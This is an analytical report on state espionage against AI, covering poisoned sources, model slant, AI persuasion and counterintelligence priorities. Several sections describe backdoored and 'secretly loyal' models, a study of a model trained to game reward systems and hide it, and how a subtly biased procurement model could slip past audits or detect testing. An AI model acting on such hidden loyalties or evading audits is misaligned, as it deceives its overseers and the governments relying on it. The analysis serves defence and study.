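### Officials who read only the summary

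A service could mislead a government through the AI systems that government officials use, without having to reach the public. Banerjee and Aarne warn that intelligence analysts could come to rely on AI systems that underestimate an adversary's capabilities, and that policymakers could receive briefings slanted towards that adversary's interests. A service could cause this by tampering with the model, or by planting false material in sources that an analyst's AI assistant searches.

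Intelligence services have long planted false reports that seem to confirm each other. During the Second World War, Juan Pujol García, a British double agent code-named Garbo, sent the Germans reports from 27 sub-agents who didn't exist. In June 1944 he persuaded them that the Normandy landings were a diversion, partly because so many of his supposed sources agreed.

An AI assistant could be misled in the same way if it counts copies as separate reports. Eleven Pravda sites carried the false figure about the Tisza, so an analyst could read in an AI summary that 11 websites had reported it. That would be accurate, but all 11 were repeating a single invention.

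A summary also leaves out clues that a reader might notice on the original page, such as a strange web address or clumsy translation. In the Demos study, 30.9 per cent of answers discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. ISD found that ChatGPT had cited an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reposted on an Azerbaijani site. The article appeared alongside reliable sources, which made it look authoritative.

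No public case shows that a service has changed a government's decision through an AI system. Agencies can reduce the risk by making analysts open the sources behind any important claim, though this uses up some of the time an AI assistant saves.

### Slant that comes with the model

A state whose companies build popular models has a more direct way to shape decisions. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, but a later private test found a similar pattern. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared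 with 24 per cent for ten Western ones.

Most of that gap came from refusals to answer questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal keeps information from the user without giving him a false belief, and it shows him that the subject is off limits.

Neither result is evidence of an intelligence operation. A model trained to satisfy China's censorship rules may behave the same way for a user in Nairobi as for one in Shanghai. Censorship can also affect foreign models, because they are trained on and search a Chinese-language web that the state controls. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that 11 leading chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. They attributed the difference mainly to the sources available in each language.

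A model's nationality can be a poor guide to its slant. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compared four open models that developers had adapted from the same base for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a ministry that chose a model by nationality alone could easily misjudge its slant.

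Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political slant the least worrying kind of tampering, because testers can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder, because developers can seldom trace a slant to particular training documents and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A slant designed by an intelligence service would probably concern subjects that censors ignore, such as which of two shipping companies is more reliable.

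### Could a model talk people round?

A slanted model would be more dangerous if it were good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026, describes four experiments involving nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

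In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21 pence.

The AI models seem to have won because they made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A state could therefore mislead people without good evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that whoever controls a persuasive model can decide which positions it argues for.

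But the experiments don't show that covert influence would work as well. The models argued openly for one side, usually for about 14 minutes, with people who were paid to take part. A chatbot that answered a routine question with 37 claims in favour of one country would soon attract attention. If it made only a few, it would no longer be more persuasive than skilled humans, though it might still match them.

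The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An assistant that people use every day could keep repeating its message, but the study didn't test repeated conversations. A state that only wants to argue with foreigners online can also use its own chatbot instead of tampering with someone else's.

### Secret loyalty

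Banerjee and Aarne use the term "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf in many situations. Such a model would look for opportunities by itself instead of waiting for a trigger, as a backdoored model does, and it might hide what it was doing. They think the same poisoned data could produce a simple bias in one model and scheming in a more capable one. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme in this way, but might gain them soon.

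Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) uses it for a hidden objective that favours a particular actor and activates under a private condition, which is much closer to a backdoor.

A model can have a hidden objective that needs no trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

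That objective had nothing to do with a foreign state. Nobody has publicly shown a model that plans for months on a government's behalf and hides this from its developer, so the most alarming version of secret loyalty is still conjecture. But a service might gain a lot from a loyalty that involves no planning, such as a slight preference for one country's companies.

### Two hundred contracts

Suppose a government uses a model to help award 10,000 contracts a year. Each contract has two bidders, one of them from country X, and an unbiased model would recommend the bidder from X 3,000 times. A model secretly biased towards X changes 200 recommendations, or 2 per cent, in X's favour, and only where the two bids are almost equal. If the contracts average $500,000 and officials follow the advice, companies from X gain $100 million of business a year.

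No single answer reveals this. For each of the 200 contracts, the model's output can include a defensible reason, such as a better delivery record, and an honest expert might have made the same choice. An auditor who read 50 files chosen at random would expect to find only one altered recommendation, and wouldn't know which it was.

The loyalty is detectable only in the totals, where X's share of recommendations rises from 30 to 32 per cent. If auditors knew that the share would otherwise be 30 per cent, they would need about 4,200 files to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. In practice they wouldn't know this baseline, because it depends on who bids each year.

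A better test is to ask the model about each file twice, once with the bidders' names and once without. Even an honest model will sometimes change its answer. If adding the names moves its answer towards X in 1 per cent of files and away from X in another 1 per cent, 800 files will produce about eight changes in each direction. The disloyal model would produce about 24 towards X and eight away, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1 per cent of the time. So about 800 files give the same 80 per cent chance of detection.

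This assumes that the auditors already suspect country X. With 50 countries to check, they would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, and about 1,700 files for each country. The test would fail if the model could identify a bidder from other details in the file or detect that it was being tested.

A service that wanted only ten contracts, for ports and telephone networks, would be harder to catch because it would alter only 0.1 per cent of the recommendations. Even if the auditors tested all 10,000 files, they would find about 110 changes towards X and 100 away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The government's best protection would be to have people award its most sensitive contracts without the model's advice.

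## Which states pursue which aims, and can defenders tell them apart?

A state's position in AI is a fair guide to what its intelligence service will want. A country a few months behind the leader gains most from theft, because its engineers could immediately use a stolen model or technique. The leader has less to copy, so it is more interested in learning how close its rivals are and slowing them down.

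| Position | Gains most from | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower | Theft | It can use what it takes | China |
| Leader | Insight, and delaying rivals | It has a lead to lose | United States |
| No frontier developer | Insight, for bargaining | It buys, hosts or funds other countries' AI | Gulf states |
| Wartime opponent | Sabotage at a chosen moment | A failure matters most during the fighting | Russia, Iran |

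A country that leads in a technology can save a lot of money by knowing what its rivals are doing. The US Air Force estimated that secrets from Adolf Tolkachev, the CIA's source in Soviet radar design, saved up to $2 billion, according to Al Bayan's *جواسيس بالمعاطف البيضاء*. Most of the savings came from redirecting or cancelling American research projects.

There are exceptions. A follower that expects the leader's AI to start improving itself may decide that delaying the leader is worth more than stealing another model. A state with no AI industry could still steal weights for its hackers to use, since running a stolen model for secret work is cheap. Some states are in two positions at once, as China would be if it went to war over Taiwan.

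A state's position in AI development is much less useful for predicting whether it will collect data from AI users or conduct influence operations, because these aims depend on its disputes rather than its computing power. Any government that wants to monitor exiles or is negotiating a trade deal has a reason to read people's prompts.

### China

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) covers the latest American threat assessment, which describes China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. That judgement is about ability and doesn't establish what China's intelligence services are after. The article also notes that the assessment omits disinformation, so it is little help on influence.

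Winton and Jarvie (2026) report in *China's spy network in the Golden State* that William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks China wants to speed up its technological development, depend less on foreign suppliers and lead in fields such as AI. These aims suit a country close behind the leader. Hannas thinks Silicon Valley is especially attractive because a spy there can find innovations at their earliest stages.

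China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), has allegedly spent at least two years secretly helping Chinese companies get advanced AI chips and gathering intelligence on the industry. Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu* attributes this to a New York Times report based on accounts from industry officials. China's developers lack chips more than anything else, so the alleged operation fits the country's position, though it is closer to smuggling than to any of the five aims.

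Other evidence points to insight as the aim. The security company Proofpoint reported that hackers aligned with China sent deceptive emails to American experts on AI policy. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) says the hackers posed as officials and as an Anthropic employee to get into cloud accounts at think tanks and universities. Those experts don't have model weights, but some may know what the US government plans to do about export controls.

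The evidence on China broadly matches the prediction, though it shows more interest in insight than the table suggests. However, in the best-documented cases, Linwei Ding and, allegedly, the companies that distilled American models took American AI technology for what look like mainly commercial reasons.

A state's motive for an operation also doesn't establish that the state was responsible. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said of the alleged Chinese operation around Nvidia that anyone who assumed the MSS wasn't at the centre of it would have to assume the ministry was incompetent. Geekweek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń. Szpiedzy od wieków polują na wynalazki* quotes him, but reports that the evidence shown to congressional staff raised doubts about whether a foreign service had directed anything. Pottinger's argument shows that the ministry had a motive, but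 it would apply equally well to any Chinese citizen who got close to Nvidia.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The broadest recent press survey is the New York Times' *Silicon Valley's A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026), which draws on court records and more than 20 interviews. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the Times found that the threat comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

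The survey is better evidence of methods than of aims. A member of Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected "honey traps", the use of romance to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year, and that many involved AI staff. One Google engineer met a woman at a New York gym who claimed to share his love of climbing, and he ran into her near his hotel the next day. Google's security team told him she was very likely a spy, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*. The doubling is hard to interpret without the number of cases, and when an approach fails this early, it is seldom possible to tell who sent the person or what they wanted.

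Russia has no AI developer near the frontier, and it is at war with Ukraine, which relies on Western technology. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian man with acting as Moscow's agent in a surveillance campaign against employees of a company understood to be Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses. No court has decided the case. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, describes alleged dossiers on employees and their families and the alleged pursuit of one woman for nearly 30 miles. Key4biz reports that investigators believe the aim was to intimidate staff over the company's support for Ukraine. But the man also allegedly photographed laptop screens at cafés near Palantir's offices, which would make more sense if he was collecting information.

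Google's security researchers found that hackers linked to Russia were concentrating on drone makers, according to California Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*. Together with the Pravda network's propaganda, this suggests that Russia is more interested in weakening Ukraine's suppliers and supporters than in building a frontier model.

The main evidence about Iran is its drone attack on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The attack fits the prediction for a wartime opponent, but it was open warfare, and there is no well-documented case of Iranian intelligence covertly sabotaging an AI system.

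North Korea doesn't fit the table, because its best-known operation against technology companies is mostly about money. Thousands of North Koreans use false identities to get remote IT jobs, and United Nations investigators estimated in 2024 that they earned the government $250 million to $600 million a year. But these workers also get an employee's access to company systems. In June 2025 American prosecutors alleged that someone abroad had used one of these schemes to open export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. An AI company that discovers such an employee therefore can't assume that he only wanted the salary.

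### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could use inside knowledge when they negotiate investments and data centres. The meetings that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly recorded at OpenAI would have provided such knowledge, but he denies the charge, and prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government.

The firmest case against a Gulf state concerns a different aim, collecting information from users to identify critics. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private information about users who criticised the kingdom's rulers. The motive had nothing to do with Saudi Arabia's place in the technology race. Such an agent would find far more at a chatbot company, because it stores what people tell its chatbot in private.

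### What did the Pentagon's 2,900 incidents measure?

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which helps American defence contractors protect secrets, publishes the best-known count of foreign attempts to get technology. According to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026), contractors with security clearances sent the agency more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025. From these, the agency identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology.

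These aren't 2,900 proven cases of espionage, and not all of them involve AI. Foreign entities did pursue AI-enabled software, but the top categories were services and other products, electronics, and aeronautic systems. The figures also cover only contractors and universities cleared for secret work, so they miss much of what happens at commercial AI developers.

The total also depends on screening. A DCSA official quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries* said the agency received 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and narrowed them to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. The 2,900 incidents are well below that but about 7 per cent more than the year before, according to Key4biz. If analysts had applied a slightly stricter standard, the count could easily have fallen instead.

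East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48 per cent of the reporting and the Near East for 19 per cent. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* finds that East Asia's share has risen over three years while the Near East's has fallen. But these regions include American allies such as Japan and Israel, and in several regions the most common collectors were commercial entities. Some of these may have been government fronts, and others may have been ordinary companies that wanted a product they weren't allowed to buy.

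The data are more useful on methods. In 28 percent of incidents, the foreign entity tried to exploit an expert, often by offering a consultancy, a peer review or a conference invitation. A spy could use any of these offers for theft or insight, and the first email would probably look the same either way.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials see themselves as the targets. According to Ekonomist, Chen Yixin, who heads the MSS, has cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cyber threats. His ministry has also warned the public about poisoned training data.

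In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. This precaution is reasonable for a country that is behind in AI if the leading country mainly wants to learn what its rivals are doing.

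The best evidence that Western services spy on technology companies comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in March 2014 that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and monitored its executives' communications. The agency wanted to know whether Huawei worked with China's army. It also wanted to understand Huawei's equipment well enough to spy on the foreign customers who bought it and, if the president gave the order, to attack their networks. One operation could therefore have served three aims: learning about the company, spying on its customers and sabotage.

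The US government replied that it doesn't pass stolen secrets to American companies to make them more competitive. That may well be true, and it is a real difference from what American officials accuse China of doing. But a technological leader can easily keep this rule, since its companies have less to learn from their rivals. No leak has shown a similar operation against a Chinese AI developer, though DeepSeek must be an obvious target.

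### What Volt Typhoon's hackers left alone

A hacker who can read a system's files can often change or delete them too. So a defender who finds an intruder may not know whether the intruder came to steal or to prepare for sabotage, and the intruder may not have decided yet.

American agencies had to judge whether the Chinese state hackers whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon were spying or preparing for sabotage. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis or war. They based this judgement partly on where the hackers had broken in. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations, some of them in Guam, where the United States has bases it would use in a war over Taiwan. Some of the victims were small and had few secrets that a foreign government would want.

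What the hackers stole also didn't fit ordinary spying. They collected passwords and diagrams of industrial equipment, and did very little else. They had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, and they returned to one victim to copy its password database again so that their logins would keep working.

Long access alone is weak evidence of sabotage, because spies also like to keep access for years. Combined with the other evidence, it made sabotage the better explanation. China denies responsibility and has called Volt Typhoon an American invention. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Americans at a private meeting took remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission, but no transcript is public. There is also no public case of the group using its access to shut anything down.

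Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to China, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It took call records and listened to some calls, which suggests espionage rather than sabotage, though the same access might have let it cut off service later.

These clues would be harder to read at an AI developer.

| Clue | Suggests theft or spying | Suggests sabotage | How it could mislead |
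|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Stored models, staff messages, customer logs | Power, cooling and backup systems | Weights and training runs may share the same machines |
| Data taken | Weights, code, conversations | Recovery plans and equipment diagrams | A thief also needs passwords and a map of the network |
| Access sought | Permission to read | Permission to change or delete | Administrators' accounts usually allow both |
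| Duration | Activity whenever a new model appears | Years of near silence | A thief may be waiting for the next model |

A water company has little worth stealing, so a foreign spy's presence there suggests an aim other than theft. Defenders can infer less from an intruder on an AI developer's training machines, where there is plenty to steal and the intruder could have any of the five aims. The nearest equivalent to Volt Typhoon would be an intruder who got into the controls of a data centre's cooling system and showed no interest in the models.

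Several weak clues can together provide stronger evidence of an intruder's aim. As an invented example, suppose one intruder in ten is preparing sabotage and the rest are thieves, and that six in ten saboteurs examine the backup systems but only one in ten thieves does. An intruder who examines them then has a 40 per cent chance of being a saboteur. A second, independent clue of equal strength raises the chance to 80 per cent.

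However, the defender has to see what the intruder is doing, and Volt Typhoon's hackers hid by using the same tools as the victims' technicians. Only about 28 per cent of people polled at a conference on defence contractors' security described their ability to detect and respond to state hackers as mature, according to Help Net Security's *Half the defense base still builds security around compliance* (2026).

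An intruder's tools can also point to the wrong country. RBC-Ukraine's *Хакери могли зламати OSINT-платформу спецслужб США* describes a suspected breach of a platform that the CIA and other American agencies use to search public information. The attackers may have used ARTEX, a hacking tool made by a Chinese developer, but anyone could download it because he had published it online. Their possible aim is easier to guess than their country, because although the platform's data weren't secret, analysts' search histories would show which countries and people American intelligence was watching.

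### What a saboteur gives up

Sabotage usually alerts the victim to an intruder in the network, whom the victim then looks for and removes. American military planners call this problem "intelligence gain/loss". Before attacking a network, they weigh what the attack would achieve against the intelligence they would lose.

The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the US military had dismantled a website that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to gather intelligence on extremists. The military thought extremists were using the site to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, but the CIA had objected that it would lose a valuable source.

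Russian hackers apparently made the same choice in Ukraine. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, some for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May. He thought they could have located phones and read text messages. They gave up whatever they had been collecting when they destroyed thousands of the company's virtual servers, so they presumably valued the disruption more.

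In peacetime, a state close behind the leader in AI usually gains more from theft than from sabotage. Suppose a Chinese service has a foothold at the leading American developer that would probably last another two years, and the company produces a new model every four months. If the service stays quiet, it could copy six models. If it sabotages the next training run, it might delay that company by three months, but it wouldn't slow the other American developers.

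A service that is spying on a system has more reason to sabotage it if war is about to begin, because a failure today is then worth much more than information that would be useful in a year. The same is true if the service is about to lose its access anyway. A spy who sees the security team closing his accounts one by one loses little by deleting whatever he can still reach. Making sabotage look like an ordinary fault partly avoids the trade-off between causing damage and keeping access, but engineers looking for the fault may find the intruder.

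### Which spies appear in the record

Most of this evidence comes from Western governments, companies and newspapers, and it covers only operations that someone detected. If two countries each ran 20 operations, and defenders caught half of the first country's and a tenth of the second's, the public record would show ten operations by the first and two by the second. Readers might conclude that the first country was five times as active, when it was only easier to catch or more closely watched.

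American prosecutors publish detailed indictments, while China usually tries spies in secret. The MSS does make some public accusations. In October 2025 it said that the NSA had hacked China's national time centre, which keeps the clocks that power grids and banks rely on. Outsiders can't verify the claim. If it is true, American agencies' reasoning about Volt Typhoon would suggest that the NSA was preparing for disruption, because a time centre holds little information useful to a spy.

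The record also overrepresents aims whose pursuit leaves evidence. Ding left copies of Google's files in a cloud account, which the company could count, whereas an engineer who mentions over dinner when the next model is due leaves investigators nothing to find.

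## What should counterintelligence protect first?

No company or government can guard everything equally well, so each has to decide which losses it most wants to prevent. Defenders usually start by listing what they have. For each item, they ask who wants it, how exposed it is and how much harm its loss would do. They then spend money where it prevents the most harm.

Baker's heat map of the AI ecosystem would cover much of this, but identifying weak points doesn't settle which to protect first. For example, text that a developer scraped from public websites may be badly exposed, but a thief would gain little by stealing it because he could collect most of it himself.

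### Three more questions

For AI, it also helps to ask whether the owner would notice the loss and could undo it, and how soon the secret would lose its value.

| What is at stake | Can the owner undo the loss? | Would he notice? | How long does the danger last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Perhaps, because copying takes time | Four to eight months |
| Algorithmic insight | No | Seldom | Until rivals find it or someone publishes it |
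| Plans and test results | No | Seldom | Until the release or the deal |
| Users' conversations | No | Seldom | From days to a lifetime |
| A model free of backdoors | Partly, once he finds the backdoor | Probably not until someone uses it | As long as the model is in use |
| A working data centre | Yes, slowly | At once | Until he rebuilds it |

The answers should affect how he spends his money. If he can't undo a loss, he should spend more on preventing it than on recovering from it. If he wouldn't notice it, he needs better detection. If the secret expires soon, slowing the thief down may be almost as good as stopping him. A limit on outbound data that delays the theft of a model by six months removes most of the model's value to the thief. The same delay doesn't protect an official whose prompts mention a debt or an illness, since a foreign service could still use that against him in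 ten years.

### An example with invented numbers

A common way to compare threats is by expected loss, which is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the harm if it does. The table uses invented figures for a single year, in arbitrary units of harm.

| Threat | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 |
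| Insight into the developer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20 | 10.8 |
| Sabotage of development | 0.1 | 0.2 | 500 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 15 |

Theft of weights and a backdoor rank equally, but the defender should not necessarily spend equally on both. Spending should depend on how much each measure would reduce the loss. Suppose the defender can afford only one of three equally priced measures.

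| Measure | Chance of success falls | Saving | Saving if the chance of a backdoor attempt is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter storage of weights | From 0.3 to 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Stricter control of meetings and documents | From 0.6 to 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Better checks on training data | From 0.3 to 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

On the original figures, he should check the training data. But if the chance of a backdoor attempt is one in a hundred instead of one in twenty, checking the data becomes the worst of the three measures. The ranking depends on the probability he knows least about. Nobody has publicly confirmed a state backdoor in a deployed model, so an analyst could defend either figure.

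He only needs to judge whether the chance of an attempt is above 2.7 per cent, because above that level checking the training data is the best choice. If he can't tell, it may be worth paying for evidence before defences, for instance by searching his existing models and data for signs of tampering.

The formula also leaves out whether a company could survive the loss. In the example, a theft of weights succeeds in 15 years out of a hundred and a backdoor in only 1.5, but the backdoor does ten times the harm, so the expected losses are equal. A company that could survive the theft but not the backdoor should still care more about the backdoor. The chances also change as attackers respond to defences. A foreign service that finds the weights well guarded may approach an engineer instead, so some of the loss that one defence prevents will reappear elsewhere.

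### Weights, know-how, integrity or people?

People who study AI security disagree about what should come first, and much of the disagreement is about these unknown numbers.

The argument for protecting weights first is that they are a complete product in one file. A thief can use them at once, the owner can't get them back, and defenders know roughly what to do, since the file sits on a limited number of machines. A stolen model may be worth little after a few months, and today's weights may not justify the expense of strong defences. There is still a good case for starting now, because those defences take years to build. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a developer could reach the third of RAND's five security levels in about a year and the fourth in two to three years. The fifth would take at least five years and a government's help, so a developer that waits until its models are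 valuable enough to deserve that protection will get it at least five years late.

The argument for protecting algorithmic insights first is that a stolen technique improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Securing the weights does little to protect such techniques, and limiting what each employee knows can slow the developer's own research. If it slows that research by a tenth, the developer loses about five weeks of progress a year, and its lead shrinks unless the secrecy sets rivals back by at least as much. That is possible for a few important discoveries but unlikely for everything its staff know, so it is more sensible to guard only a small number of chosen secrets.

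Banerjee and Aarne want more attention for integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the model. Integrity is one of the three things that information security traditionally protects, along with secrecy and availability. Companies already pay for availability, they argue, because outages drive customers away. RAND's work on model weights has begun to address secrecy, but nobody has produced an equivalent for integrity, with a list of attacks and graded defences.

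They illustrate the danger with an imaginary case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a popular coding agent, which then plants subtle flaws whenever it recognises an American software project. The developer discovers this nine months later and could easily replace the model. But by then the agent has written so much code that companies and agencies can't tell the sound programs from the flawed ones, and they have to rewrite years of work.

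Integrity has been neglected, which is a good reason to think that the next million dollars would do more there than on protecting weights. But neglect doesn't make an attack likely, and Banerjee and Aarne accept that states currently have little reason to sabotage models. Their case is strongest for cheap precautions that would be useful even if no state attacked. For example, a developer that records where its training data came from can trace an ordinary mistake as easily as foreign sabotage.

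The remaining camp would start with people, and it has the most evidence from real cases. Linwei Ding and Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter manager who spied for Saudi Arabia, both used the access their employers had given them. A recruited employee can also serve any of the five aims, so making recruitment harder reduces several losses at once. If better monitoring of staff cut the chance of success by a fifth for all four threats in the example, it would save 10.2, slightly more than checking the training data. If the chance of a backdoor attempt were only 0.01, monitoring would still save 7.8 and would easily be the best choice. The one-fifth reduction is invented, like the other figures, but the value of a broad measure depends less on any single guess.

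Vetting is hard to do well. An American security clearance can involve questions about debts, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health treatment, and sometimes a polygraph test. Many of the best AI engineers have family abroad, so a check on foreign contacts would flag plenty of loyal people and might drive some to other employers. A check at hiring also misses anyone who changes later, as Ding apparently did. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends repeated checks, especially when an employee gains access to more sensitive material.

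Companies may also be watching the wrong people. If they vet their engineers but exempt their executives, they leave out the people who know most about their plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report on a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China denies this, and no court has tested the claim.

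None of these camps puts users' conversations first, although some of the secrets in those conversations stay sensitive the longest. One reason may be that most work on AI security concerns developers, while a leaked conversation mainly harms the user.

### What a panel of experts chose

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to rank defensive measures, though it doesn't rank the assets they protect. Researchers from RAND and Irregular, an AI security company, invited 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to a workshop and asked them to rate the importance of many projects on a scale of 1 to 5. They then converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how they had described each rating to the experts.

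Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it. To calculate cost-effectiveness, they divided a project's average importance by its effort, then divided the result by the number of existing groups plus one. If two groups already work on a project, a new group gets a third of the credit.

| Measure | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
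|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing intelligence on threats with developers | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Hardware that protects weights and data while in use | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Security audits of AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof storage for weights | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Background checks for sensitive staff | 24.2 | 0.48 |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

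Deterrence ranked first in importance. It reduces the chance of an attempt, whereas most security work reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the example, cutting the chance of an attempt on the weights from a half to a third would lower the expected loss by 5, as much as tighter storage would. The agenda argues that a foreign state may currently see little risk in stealing from a private American company because the US government hasn't said how it would respond. It suggests that the government commit to responses such as economic sanctions.

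But a threat of sanctions works only if the government can say who was responsible, and the agenda acknowledges that proving this in public is harder than knowing it. A declared strategy could also reveal which assets are valuable and poorly protected. Deterrence is better suited to sabotage, which the victim usually notices eventually, than to the theft of a training method through conversation, which may go unnoticed.

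The exact order shouldn't carry much weight. A rating of 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4, so if a single expert had given deterrence a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen by at least six points, enough to drop it from first place to fifth or lower. The experts also disagreed more about deterrence than about most other projects.

The agenda also discloses a conflict of interest. Irregular sells security assessments and red-teaming, which means attacking a client's systems to find their weaknesses. Audits and specifications for red-teaming ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Outside experts gave the ratings and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, so the conflict doesn't discredit the result, but it is a reason to want a second panel that Irregular didn't help design.

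The table's importance and cost-effectiveness scores lead to very different plans. The public collection of guidance is the most cost-effective project, but it had the lowest importance score of any project the agenda published figures for, and it wouldn't hinder a capable foreign service. Protecting weights with special hardware scored high for importance and close to zero for cost-effectiveness. A small charity should probably go by cost-effectiveness, while a government that can afford a ten-year programme should pay more attention to importance.

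None of the agenda's final 18 areas is devoted to backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne could cite this as further proof of neglect, but a sceptic could reply that the experts had considered the threat and thought others more urgent. We can't tell from the published scores which is right.

### The American strategy

The US government's priorities are less specific. ODNI's 2024 counterintelligence strategy sets nine unranked goals for three years. It names AI as something to protect only in a footnote to the sixth goal, which lists it with other critical technologies such as biotechnology and robotics. Elsewhere, the strategy describes AI mainly as a tool for spies and for counterintelligence.

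The strategy's goals cover most of what a foreign service might want from AI. They include protecting technology, personal data, infrastructure and supply chains, and countering foreign influence. But an official with a limited budget couldn't use the strategy to decide whether to protect a developer's model weights or a ministry's prompts first.

Washington took the subject more seriously than the footnote suggests. Two months later, a presidential memorandum made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", as *AI Security Priorities* notes. In June 2026, another memorandum directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

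The 2024 counterintelligence strategy appears to be the latest. In September 2026, ODNI's *Resources* web page still featured it and listed no successor. In U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, members of the House of Representatives have proposed reorganising the counterintelligence system around a new National Counterintelligence Center.

### The order depends on the defender

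A frontier developer, a defence ministry and a country that buys its AI from abroad face different losses, so they shouldn't share one list.

| Defender | What to protect first | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Weights, a few key techniques, the training process | Plans that will soon be public |
| Defence ministry | Systems that have to work in a war, and what staff type into them | The supplier's weights |
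| State that buys foreign models | Officials' conversations, and advice on large decisions | Theft of models it doesn't own |

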